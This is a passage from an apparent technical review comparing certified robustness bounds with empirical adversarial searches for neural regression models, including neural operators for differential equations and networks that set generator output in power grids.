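Few regression studies report both an attack and a certificate for the same network. One exception is the comparison on rotated digits by Zhang and Frank, who describe the robustness of regression models as less explored than that of classifiers. Recent work on forecasting and power systems mostly measures attacks alone. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) reports the relative change in forecasting error under attack, and *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for inputs where a network's predictions deviate most from the equations of a power grid.

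*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) certifies a limit on a different error, the distance between a network's prediction and the unknown true function, assuming that the true function's gain is known. The limit grows with the distance to the nearest training example. It doesn't measure how much an attack could add to the loss.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the forces along a beam, and predicts the solution of a differential equation. Hsiang and colleagues allowed the input to change by up to 0.001 at every point and calculated the width of the range that contains all possible outputs. They compared this width with the largest difference between any two outputs in a search over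 4,096 altered inputs.

The next table gives the ratio of the certified width to the width found. CROWN encloses each activation between two straight lines and carries these through the network. It checks the network only at fixed grid points, while Hsiang and colleagues' own methods cover every point in between:

| Equation | CROWN on a grid | Best method covering all points |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 4.1 | 4.9 |
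| Helmholtz, one dimension | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 451 | 7.5 |
| Burgers, space and time | 799 | 4.9 |

The networks in the first two rows have one main layer and the others have two. Hsiang and colleagues report that their bounds grow exponentially looser with depth when the input can change, so they didn't certify the robustness of an eight-layer weather model. They could, however, certify its highest predicted temperature in California for one fixed input.

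The result for the Helmholtz equation shows how much a weak search can contribute to the ratio. Hsiang and colleagues set this equation close to resonance, where it amplifies waves of one frequency about 50 times. They searched only over combinations of smooth waves with a total height of at most 0.001. The best of these should produce an output wave 0.05 high and therefore 0.1 wide, which matches the 0.0997 they found.

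A square wave of the same height would be a stronger attack, producing a width of about 0.127, because it contains a smooth wave 4/π (about 1.27) times as tall. The certificate covers only smooth inputs, but slightly rounding the square wave's corners would make it smooth and hardly weaken it. If the network behaves like the equation it was trained on, the certified width of 0.137 is only about 7% too large, and most of the 37% gap comes from the search.

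Giraud and colleagues studied networks that choose how much power each generator in an electricity grid should produce. They measured how far the choices could exceed the generators' limits when demand at each point in the grid varies between 60% and 100% of its normal value. This range is much larger than a typical attack budget. They compared the worst of 5,000 random test cases with a certified worst case, for networks trained normally and for networks trained with a penalty on the certified violation. The table gives the results for networks that predict voltages, from which the generator output follows. The units are multiples of a fixed reference power:

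| Connection points in the grid | Normal training, worst test case | Normal training, certified | With penalty, worst test case | With penalty, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 68.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.21 | 71.0 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 172 | 3.70 | 17.2 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

For the largest grid, the penalty reduced the ratio of the certified violation to the worst test case from about 5,100 to 6. The penalty made the networks easier to certify, but the table doesn't show that it made them safer. In the grid with 57 connection points, the true worst violation lies between 0.10 and 68.9 after normal training and between 0.30 and 0.73 with the penalty. The normally trained network could therefore have the smaller true worst violation, although the bounds don't guarantee it.

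Both ends of these ranges could be improved. One end comes from random test cases, which are weaker than a deliberate attack. For the certified end, Giraud and colleagues ran a binary search, using a verification program at each step to check whether the violation could exceed a given value. They lowered the certified value only when the program proved that the violation couldn't exceed it. They stopped the search after 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones, and say that more computing time could tighten the results.

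More time may not be enough to tighten the bound for networks that predict voltages. Giraud and colleagues still found large certified violations after they shrank the range of demand until demand hardly varied, and they attribute this to the nonlinear formulas that turn voltages into power. These formulas can also amplify real errors. In a power line with very low resistance to changes in current, a voltage error of 0.01 becomes a current error of about 50, and training can't reduce this amplification because it comes from the grid itself.
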